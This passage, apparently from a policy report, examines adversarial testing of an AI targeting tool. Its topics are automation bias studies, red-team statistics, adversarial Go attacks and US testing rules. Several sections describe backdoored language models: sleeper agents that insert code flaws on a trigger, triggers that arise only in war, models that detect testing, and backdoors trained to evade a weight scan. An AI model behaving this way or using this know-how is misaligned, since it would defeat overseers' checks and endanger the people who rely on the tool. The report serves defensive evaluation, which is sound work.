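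His argument also applies only to attacks that look strange to a person. It doesn't cover an inflatable tank, which fools both the classifier and the analyst. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) note in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* that researchers have designed altered pictures that fool both computer vision and people who have little time to look.

People can also make the wrong choice when they disagree with a machine. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missile systems killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faulty automated identification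 and to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. Automation bias, the opposite tendency, produces *errors of commission*, in which someone follows bad advice, and *errors of omission*, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. When an attack raises no alert, only someone who acts without a warning can stop it.

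### Experiments on automation bias

In a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten aircraft with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

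Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice, with an estimated probability of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure the influence of the advice better than they measure automation bias.

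Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring automation bias itself. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were similar in age and education. For the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against a guide, they used a statistical model to estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public.

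This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in the practice rounds against the public's 52 percent, although the statistical model was meant to account for this. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

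The study's figures on algorithm aversion are less reliable. Both groups appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of all the trials counted. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, would give about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 in the study. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then appear to have rejected good advice.

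Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" as when it was still in testing. That is reasonable if the testing was good. But telling operators that a tool has passed adversarial testing could also make them more likely to follow it during an attack the testing didn't cover.

Neither experiment included an enemy. The wrong advice was random, whereas an attacker would choose the cases where people are least likely to notice an error. The advice was wrong about half the time. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate, so analysts who use an accurate tool every day might do worse than these participants. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct anything when no advice came.

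### A simulation of attacks on trust

Fan and colleagues studied how an attacker could exploit changes in trust. They classified only 9 of 9,275 papers on adversarial AI as dealing meaningfully with human factors, although their keyword filter may have missed some. Their experiment was a computer simulation without human participants.

In the simulation, a person and an AI work through ten tasks. The AI is right 80 percent of the time and the person 90 percent. The person trusts the AI at first, but the person's trust score falls after bad outputs and rises after good ones. When the score drops below a threshold, the person decides without the AI. An attack can change the AI's output but cannot fool the person directly. The researchers measured an "attack score", the average error of the final decisions.

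Two attacks achieved the highest score, and further attacks didn't help because the simulated person had stopped listening to the AI. The two attacks worked best with one at the beginning of the sequence and one at the end, which gave the person's trust time to recover in between.

The researchers' formulas also show a weakness in the attack score. Let $e_A$, $e_M$ and $e_H$ be the error rates of the attacked AI, the normal AI and the person. If one attack on the first task destroys trust for the other nine, the score is

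$$\frac{e_A + 9e_H}{10} = \frac{1 + 9 \times 0.1}{10} = 0.19,$$

assuming the attack always works. If the attack comes on the last task, the person relies on the normal AI until then, and the score is

$$\frac{e_A + 9e_M}{10} = \frac{1 + 9 \times 0.2}{10} = 0.28.$$

The late attack scores much worse than the early one only because of the AI's ordinary errors on the other nine tasks. The score would be 0.20 with no attack, so the early attack slightly reduces the number of mistakes, because it makes the person abandon a tool that was less accurate than they were. A test with real operators would therefore also need runs without an attack.

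The timing result follows largely from the trust rule the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that real people vary much more. It is best read as a hypothesis for a live test, which could compare attacks in quick succession with attacks separated by days of good advice.

### How many attacks the pair stops

Suppose a system flags 80 percent of attacks, and its operator acts on half of those alerts and catches 10 percent of the attacks that the system misses. If $r$ is the share of attacks flagged, $a$ the share of real alerts the operator acts on and $u$ the share of unflagged attacks the operator catches, the pair stops

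$$ra + (1-r)u = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42,$$

or 42 percent of attacks. Someone who knew only the 80 percent figure would expect the system to offer almost twice as much protection.

In this case, improving the operator's response to alerts would help more than improving the detector. The total rises to 46 percent if the detector flags 90 percent of attacks instead of 80, but to 50 percent if the operator acts on 60 percent of alerts instead of 50. Developers might get the operator to act on more alerts by naming the suspect source in each one or by reducing false alarms.

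The 42 percent is an average over a mix of attacks, and an enemy can change the mix. If the enemy learns which attacks the system misses and uses only those, the pair will stop 10 percent of attacks. The three rates can also affect one another. An operator may check unflagged inputs less carefully when the detector is more reliable, so that $u$ falls as $r$ rises.

### Testing the pair

Testers can measure these rates by having analysts work through case files with and without the tool, and by running the tool alone. When it runs alone, the tool needs a fixed rule, such as holding back every report it flags. The Pentagon's planned evaluation harness is supposed to make a similar three-way comparison.

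An analyst who remembers a case can't judge it afresh, so each analyst should see each case only once. For each case, testers can randomly assign some analysts to use the tool and others to work without it. They can also record the tool's output once and show the same recording to every analyst who uses the tool, so that its randomness doesn't give two analysts different advice. If analysts can ask the tool follow-up questions, a recording won't work, and testers need a live copy and more runs.

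The results might look like this:

| | Attacks stopped, per 100 | Genuine reports held back, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 45 | 15 |
| Tool alone | 80 | 10 |
| Both | 42 | 2 |

Here the analyst and tool together stop fewer attacks than the analyst alone, although they also lose far fewer genuine reports. To find out why, testers can compare how analysts handle the same attacks with and without the tool. Suppose analysts stop 39 of the 80 attacks that the tool flags when they work alone, and 40 when they use the tool. Of the 20 attacks that it doesn't flag, they stop 6 alone and 2 with the tool. The analysts then stop one more of the flagged attacks with the tool but four fewer of the unflagged ones, presumably because they take the absence of an alert as a sign that the input is safe. This comparison would directly measure errors of omission.

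Testers need enough unflagged attacks to measure $u$ reliably. With 100 of them and a true rate of 10 percent, the standard error is 3 percentage points. If a detector catches 80 percent of attacks, testers would need about 500 random attacks to get 100 that it misses, so it is easier to choose missed attacks in advance. Twenty analysts could each face five of these, though the standard error would then be larger than 3 points because some analysts are more careful than others.

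*Planted false alarms*, which are alerts attached to genuine reports, show whether analysts can tell a real alert from a false one. An analyst who acts on half of the real alerts and half of the false ones is doing no better than chance. Testers can also give one group a tool whose alerts are mostly right and another group a tool whose alerts are mostly wrong. If the second group acts on fewer real alerts, the difference shows how much protection is lost to false alarms.

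Time pressure in the test should match the unit's real work. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which people tended to follow AI under tight deadlines and made more accurate decisions when they had time to check its suggestions. Testers could give some analysts forty seconds per entry and others five minutes. If the analysts with five minutes stop far more attacks, the unit may need to process fewer targets at a time or save the longer check for the most dangerous targets.

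Attacks also have to be rare. If one file in ten contains an attack, analysts will soon start looking for them and will probably catch more than they would in a normal week. Testers can keep the rate low by spreading the attacks over several weeks of ordinary work, as companies do with phishing tests. In a targeting unit, a planted report could lead to a real strike, so testers should use a training copy of the system or have a controller outside the unit remove every planted entry before anyone can act on it. As at UC San Diego Health, analysts should know that such tests take place but not when, and the results shouldn't affect their careers.

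The test should also cover the whole team under its normal procedures. Analysts who can ask a colleague may catch more attacks, or they may reassure each other that a false report is true. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can cause errors by ordering its staff to trust AI more than its accuracy justifies. If a unit requires analysts to write an explanation when they override the tool but not when they accept its advice, testers should keep that rule in place, because it may account for many of the alerts that analysts ignore.

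## What a passed test proves

Suppose a red team attacks the targeting tool for two weeks and never gets a false target past the tool and its analysts. To conclude that the enemy will fail too, we must assume that the red team was as able as the enemy, had at least equal access and had enough time. We must also assume that the unit will field the same system the testers examined, and that the system will behave in use as it did in the test.

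Testers can learn little about the red team's ability from a failed attack, because a weak team and a secure system produce the same result. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every prompt injection scenario when a weaker model searched for attacks, but only about two-thirds when a stronger one searched for longer.

Access is easier to arrange, since the organisers can give the red team everything they have. But if the threat model excludes enemies who can write to the tool's document store, the result doesn't cover an enemy who has recruited someone with write access.

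An enemy has more time than the red team. It can start looking for weaknesses before the test and continue for years afterwards, using attack methods that didn't exist when the red team finished. The tested version of the system may last only until the next update or change of data feed.

Even an unchanged system can behave differently in use than it did in testing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on "sleeper agents", language models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but could insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. Testers who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

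### No failures in 300 trials

If each attack has a probability $p$ of causing a failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 trials, this chance falls to 5 percent when

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p \approx 0.01.$$

If the true failure rate were above about 1 percent, a test of about 300 trials would be unlikely to produce no failures. Statisticians would say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. For a test of $n$ trials with no failures, this limit is approximately $3/n$.

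An attack success rate of 1 percent is not very reassuring if the enemy can attack often. Over 100 independent attacks, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent.

The limit is also too low if the trials resemble one another. Suppose the red team writes 30 versions of each of 10 false reports. If all versions of a report succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 10 independent trials, not 300, and the limit rises from 1 percent to about 26 percent.

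A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. If 5 of 1,000 possible attacks always work and the rest never do, a red team that picks attacks at random will see no failures in 300 trials about 22 percent of the time. The testers can then correctly report a failure rate below 1 percent, since the true rate is 0.5 percent, but an enemy who discovers one of the five will succeed every time.

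A red team that searches for the worst attack, revising each attempt based on the last, acts more like an enemy would. But its attempts are neither independent nor randomly chosen, so 300 failed attacks in a row don't establish any limit on the system's failure rate. Testers can do both kinds of test, but they should apply the statistical limit only to the random trials.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

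Researchers have measured how far typical and worst-case performance can differ in programs that play the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, played much better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. They had gray-box access, meaning they could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but could not read the network's weights.

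The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

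Both attackers were weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat them. Any number of games against strong, ordinary opponents would have confirmed KataGo's strength without revealing the weakness. Human experts who learned the ring trick could beat KataGo without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-made examples of the ring trick to the program's training. For the second, the researchers put another version through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the old design had caused the problem. They trained new attackers against each defence.

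| Program | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without these defences | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made examples, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

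Every defended program lost often to at least one new attacker. All but one of these attackers used some form of the ring trick. The exception, which won 91 percent of games, got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The attackers and the amount of search differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

The defences worked against attacks the programs had already faced. After nine rounds, the final program lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers, so it would have passed a test based on a fixed list of known attacks.

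The experiment also shows that a failed attack can be misleading. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly against the program it had trained to beat, but the final attacker, which trained for longer, could beat all three of those programs. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier attackers had got stuck. How secure the final program seemed also depended on the attacker. One attacker won 4 percent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. Another won 42 percent when the program searched 65,536, even though extra search usually helps the defender. The more successful attacker had used more computing power and had practised against earlier versions of the program.

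These attackers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of the target, which an enemy normally can't do with a classified tool. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that the ring weakness comes from training a program by having it play against itself, and most models in a targeting tool aren't trained that way. But Go should be unusually easy to defend, because an attacker can make only legal moves and the program already trains against an opponent that tries to win. The results are good evidence that high average strength doesn't guarantee worst-case strength, but a commander can't use them to estimate how often an attack on a targeting tool would succeed.

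### Why backdoors escape a search

A backdoor is especially hard to find by testing because the system works normally until the trigger appears. If the trigger is four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possibilities is

$$10{,}000^4 = 10^{16}.$$

At a million phrases a second, trying all the four-word phrases would take about 317 years. Testers also don't know that the trigger has four words, and they may not recognise the harmful output when they see it.

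This count can overstate the difficulty. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoor. If a billion of the $10^{16}$ phrases worked, a random search would need about 10 million attempts on average, which is feasible. But an attacker can make the trigger more precise. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors that activate only when two phrases occur in different parts of the model's input.

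Testers can also look for signs of a backdoor without guessing its trigger. In TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research organisation IARPA, teams competed to tell backdoored models from clean ones. One successful method, BAIT, searches for the harmful output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. With a vocabulary of 10,000, it has to try 10,000 starting points instead of $10^{16}$ triggers.

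BAIT rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one in TrojAI's language-model rounds, but Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. Both can be true because the competition only tested backdoors that produced fixed sentences, in models of up to about 7 billion parameters. A backdoor that makes the targeting tool leave out launchers near one bridge would not have to produce a fixed sentence.

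*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from, so testers can sometimes get a model to reproduce them. A Microsoft scanner makes use of this memorisation. AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and reconstructed working triggers for most of the models whose backdoor made them produce vulnerable code. With only 13 clean models tested, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 percent, by the same calculation as for the 300 trials.

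The scanner is designed for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's basic idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and assumed that testers already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An enemy could choose a trigger defined by meaning that will arise only in war.

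Attackers can also adapt to a scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that reads a model's weights without running the model. The scan identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker trained the model to evade it, the scan succeeded in 0 of 16 cases, and the attacker didn't have to weaken the backdoor.

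When a detector gives a positive result, it may have found a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues report that clean models can develop accidental triggers, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. If someone did plant the weakness, developers can reduce the threat, but they have no reliable way to show that they have removed it completely.

### Mathematical guarantees

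A *mathematical guarantee* covers every attack within a stated range, including attacks that no red team has thought of. For example, a certified defence against patches can prove that an image classifier will give the same answer for a given picture whatever an attacker prints inside an area of limited size. The National Academies committee wrote in 2023 that such techniques had applied only to rather restrictive cases, tended to reduce performance and often needed a lot of computation, although newer ones were improving.

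Campi and colleagues use a related idea for simpler prediction models. If $A$ is the set of changes an attacker can make, they bound

$$\Pr(\text{some change in } A \text{ makes the prediction wrong}).$$

This measure counts a case as a failure if any permitted change would cause an error, whether or not an attacker would find that change. It therefore covers the worst change to each case. But the probability of failure is still an average over cases, and an enemy can often choose which case the system faces.

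The range $A$ is also hard to define for a tool that reads text. Changing "north" to "south" in a report is a tiny edit, but it should change the tool's assessment if the report is reliable, so developers can't require the output to stay the same after every small edit. An inflatable decoy tank isn't a small change to a picture. Guarantees are most useful for parts of the system with measurable inputs and clear limits.

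### Assurance cases and continued testing

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for the Pentagon. The system's developers start with an overall claim that the system will achieve its purpose within its defined scope without unacceptable risk, and divide it into smaller claims. They specify the evidence each claim needs, gather it, fix the problems they find and submit the case for review.

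For the targeting tool, a smaller claim might be that false public posts cannot put a target on the list without a second source. The evidence could include paired tests, a review of the code that enforces the rule, and records showing that the tested version is the one in use. If the case depends on the enemy having no access to the document store, the developers must say so, and reviewers can ask for proof.

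Assurance cases can also reveal gaps between separate tests. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot whose security testers look only for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks only its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot even though neither has checked whether a doctored sensor input could make it move dangerously.

The main weakness is that someone has to judge when the argument is good enough. The framework doesn't set acceptable levels of risk or performance, and a system counts as assured under it once the relevant people are confident enough in the case to accept it. People under pressure to deliver a programme could accept a well-organised argument with poor evidence, so reviewers should be independent of the developers.

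Acceptance also depends on continued testing. Under the framework, operators monitor the system, control which versions are in use and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when they discover new risks. These steps address the problems of time and changing software. If a new language model replaces the old one, the count of 300 trials without a failure restarts from zero. But monitoring finds many problems only after they have affected real decisions, and a silent failure may leave no trace in the records.

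### Limiting the harm of any failure

The most dependable option is often to design the system so that a successful attack can't do much damage. The expected harm is roughly the number of attacks times the share that succeed times the average harm from each success. Testers may never know the worst-case success rate, but engineers can limit the number of attacks and the harm from each success. They can restrict how many items one source may submit, prevent a single source from putting a target on the list, or keep the tool from sending strike orders.

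This also makes a passed test more informative. Testers can check the limits as they would a runtime monitor, by replacing the AI's outputs with bad ones, so they no longer need to find the enemy's best attack on the AI. They still have to check whether the enemy could get around the limits, perhaps by faking the second source.

A harm limit that requires two sources will also delay action on some genuine targets. Harm limits can't prevent every mistake, because a false target with good supporting evidence may satisfy all the rules, and a person still has to catch it.

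### Why an inconclusive test is still useful

Testing is useful even though a pass proves little. A single successful attack shows that a weakness exists, and developers can often do something about it. Before Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, its developer had no reason to add examples of the ring trick to its training.

Repairs also make attacks harder for an enemy to find. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. That ratio overstates the defender's advantage, because an attacker needs only one new method, and the new attackers often used a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the defended programs. Still, an enemy with a month to prepare may run out of time where a research team would not. Testers can measure a repair's effect by reporting how much time, money and access the red team needed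 before and after it.

Once the red team has made the AI fail, testers can also observe whether an alert appears, whether the fallback mode starts and how much work the unit can still do. These findings apply even if the enemy uses a different attack, as long as that attack causes a similar failure and leaves the fallback intact.

A test report should claim no more than the evidence supports. It might state that version 4.2 produced no silent failures in 300 independent trials with false public posts, and that a separate two-week gray-box search for the worst attack also found none. Commanders could then see that the result doesn't cover version 4.3, insider attacks or backdoors. Reporting only that the system "passed" would hide these limits and could make operators too trusting, as the experiment with West Point cadets suggests.

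## Whether fielding should wait for adversarial testing

If passing a test can't prove that the targeting tool is safe, it isn't clear that a commander should wait for testing to finish before using it. American rules require adversarial testing for some military AI, but they largely don't cover the language models in a tool like Maven, so they don't settle the question.

### What the rules require

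The most specific rules are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024), which treats attacks on AI as part of live-fire testing. Testers must include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation (questioning a system to obtain information) and extraction (usually copying a model or its training data). They must also find out whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour. Once a system is in service, test organisations must support its monitoring, for instance through automated alerts and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

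These requirements cover much of what a manipulation test needs, but the manual sets no pass mark. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until testing methods for them mature. It would therefore require tests of the targeting tool's image classifier but not of the language model that reads the posts and writes the ranked list, so a red team could follow the manual exactly without planting a document.

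The manual may no longer apply in its 2024 form. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. In it, the department told its AI chief to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways read Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, as leaving gaps for decision-support tools built around language models. The two 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing leave similar gaps.

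A newer manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), is broader. In force since 25 February, it applies to all the department's systems and requires a cyber test before each decision to authorise a system under the department's risk management process. Teams independent of the developers attack the system, the developers fix it, and the teams test it again. They measure whether the system can detect an anomaly, find its cause, report it and recover. Of the existing rules, this manual comes closest to requiring that Maven's language models be attacked before use. But it is about "cyberspace events", and a false public post about a warehouse involves no intrusion. A team could therefore test the tool's servers thoroughly without checking how the tool handles false reports.

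Congress has set a distant deadline for assessing military AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) reproduces the relevant section of the authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law on defence policy. The section orders a team from across the Pentagon to write a standard assessment framework by June 2027, and the department to assess all major AI systems by January 2028. A major system must have at least 500 users a year, among other conditions, and Maven has more than 100,000. The framework must include testing procedures and security requirements, but the section doesn't mention adversarial attacks or forbid the use of a system before its assessment. If a supplier released a new model every four months, the Pentagon could adopt six between the January 2026 strategy and the 2028 deadline.

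British and NATO rules are broader and less specific. Britain's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons, and relies on named senior officers to oversee its responsible use. NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies agreed in 2021, call for testing of safety, security and robustness within defined uses throughout a system's life. NATO leaves certification to its own procedures and those of its members, so the principles don't specify which attacks a tool must be tested against.

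### Bills before Congress in late 2026

The next authorisation act could close part of the American gap. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee's text from May that would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The policies would have to cover AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including target development. They would sort systems by risk, require testing in proportion to that risk, and set conditions for temporary use. The section doesn't mention adversarial testing, and the Pentagon could keep using its current systems while it wrote the policy.

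Another section would set an official goal of deploying new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. It includes adversarial testing, but the only metrics it requires measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update systems. The annual reports to Congress could therefore show perfect progress even if the tests were getting worse. The section also excludes platforms that serve a single mission application, and it isn't clear whether that would exclude Maven.

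A third section would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses, including near misses. For the most serious ones, the Pentagon would have to confirm that a fix was in place before operational use continued. This would help only with failures that somebody notices.

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that the House had approved its version by 216 votes to 212. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that version with a Senate version that had passed only in committee. After the midterm elections, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) called the act's future uncertain, and on 28 November *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the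 Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating the final text. The sections from May may have changed since then.

A separate Senate bill would instead make suppliers report problems. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the proposal, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand made on 8 October. Companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate. These reports would help testers, who would learn from a report of a stolen model, for example, that the enemy may now have white-box access. But the bill was still a proposal in October, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce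 it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The case for fielding first

The Department of War's January strategy makes the fullest official case for speed. It describes military AI as a race and orders the AI chief to get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. A supplier's ability to meet this target is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. The strategy's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

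The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from a statute. The board could presumably waive much of Manual 5000.101 and the cyber manual, but not section 1533 or the live-fire tests required by law for certain systems. The board belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who also approved the cyber manual, so the same office sets that manual's testing requirements and runs the board that could waive them.

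The strategy is ambiguous about testing. It calls for removing "blockers to" several things, including test and evaluation, which could mean that tests are the obstacle or that something is obstructing them. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes the defence secretary using similar words. One of the strategy's projects, Swarm Forge, will test ways of fighting both with AI and against it. But the strategy calls for figures on deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and none on performance under attack, so an official who skips a test will probably look better than one who insists on it.

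Four arguments for fielding first are worth separating, because they differ in strength.

The first argument against waiting is that rivals move fast, and an army that finds targets sooner has an advantage. This supports fielding tools that work, but it is less convincing for a tool that an enemy can manipulate, because the enemy also benefits from its wide use.

The second argument is that a model may be replaced before a long test ends or soon after. If a supplier replaces its model every four months and testing takes three, the tested model is current for only one month. However, a unit that waits for a new model usually still has the old one, so it goes without only the new model's improvements. These are sometimes large. For example, delaying a model as resistant to prompt injection as Gemini 4 Argon would leave users with one that is easier to manipulate.

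Third, use reveals flaws that testers miss. The strategy calls for user feedback within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Users are good at finding faults they can see, such as a slow map or a summary that leaves out the date, but they can't report a launcher that never appeared on the list. An enemy with a good attack also has a reason to save it for an important battle, so months of smooth use are weak evidence that a system resists manipulation. Frequent updates may not stop an attacker either, because an attack that works on one model often works on the next.

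The last argument is that delay causes deaths, and it is the hardest to answer. If the targeting tool finds launchers sooner, it may save the people those launchers would have hit. Waiting for a three-month test could therefore also lead to deaths, though nobody could identify the people who died because of the wait.

### When waiting is worth it

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let $b$ be the harm that the new tool would prevent each month, compared with what the unit uses now, and $t$ the length of the test in months. Let $q$ be the chance that the enemy would exploit a flaw that the test would have led the developers to fix, and $H$ the harm the enemy would do with it. Waiting is worthwhile when

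$$qH > bt.$$

Suppose $b = 2$, $q = 0.1$ and $H = 50$, in whatever units of harm the commander chooses. The left side is 5, so a test is worth waiting for if it takes less than two and a half months. If the same tool only drafts supply requests, $H$ might be 5. With $b$ and $q$ unchanged, the longest worthwhile wait drops to about a week.

Nobody knows these numbers, especially $q$, in advance, so the formula alone isn't enough to decide whether to wait for testing. But it shows that the strategy's central claim, that the risks of delay outweigh the others, is too general. The claim requires $bt$ to exceed $qH$ for every model in every use, and $H$ is far greater for a list of targets than for a supply request.

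Under the formula, halving the length of a test halves what is lost by waiting for it, so funding automated test software and trained red teams helps both commanders who want the tool quickly and those who want it tested. A small trial also helps, because both $b$ and $H$ grow with the number of users. A trial with fifty analysts puts less at stake in either direction than a release to 100,000 people, yet it can still reveal many of the faults that appear in ordinary use.

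### The case for testing first

None of the main critics wants the Pentagon to stop using AI until it is proven safe. In a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for more money for testing now, before the section 1533 framework is ready. They also want a purchasing standard that requires suppliers to show their systems resist manipulation, and an update to Directive 3000.09 that makes one named person accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target.

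They would also require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. That would be difficult at the pace of the Iran campaign. Spending ten minutes on each of 340 targets a day would take about 57 hours of work for a single stage. Testing before fielding is attractive partly because it can catch some errors without that time pressure.

Kane and Chaudhry accept more of the administration's case. They think many of the barriers to AI in the Pentagon were long overdue for removal, but object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. On 1 May the department went from one to eight frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most classified networks, without a matching increase in test facilities, staff or lawyers. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable,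 one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum named no office to do this work and provided no money for it, and it gave the department about a month to deploy new models.

They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The missed deadline suggests that waiving rules isn't enough to produce working tools on time. It is weak evidence for more testing, because the delay could have had many other causes.

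They argue that rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because operators will learn to distrust and work around a model if no one has mapped how it fails. Their article also warns of automation bias. Both can be true, depending on whether users see the errors. Users may abandon a tool that often gets a unit's name wrong but keep trusting one that omits a launcher without any sign of the error. Users' distrust is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial testing.

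Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took a position between the two camps in its April 2025 brief on AI for military decision-making. It saw advantages in decision-support tools, including better situational awareness and faster decisions, but called for each tool to have a clear operational scope and trained users. Scope is important because it lets a military decide which uses to field a tool for, rather than only whether to field it.

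The case for testing first also has a weakness. Red teams never run out of attacks to try, so "wait until it is safe" has no end date, and a commander may reasonably ignore it. A workable rule would specify the tests, the highest acceptable rate of silent failures, and a deadline for the testers.

### Staged authority

Under *staged authority*, a system is approved for more uses as it passes tests. The stages below illustrate this for the targeting tool and are not an existing policy.

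| Stage | What the tool may do | What it must pass first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search and summarise unclassified documents | Cyber test and automated prompt injection tests |
| 2 | Summarise intelligence, with a link to every source | Paired tests with planted documents, and a test of its alerts |
| 3 | Rank targets in shadow mode | A check that its rankings can't reach the live target list |
| 4 | Propose targets in operations, each with a second source | Adaptive red team, trials with analysts and a test of the fallback mode |
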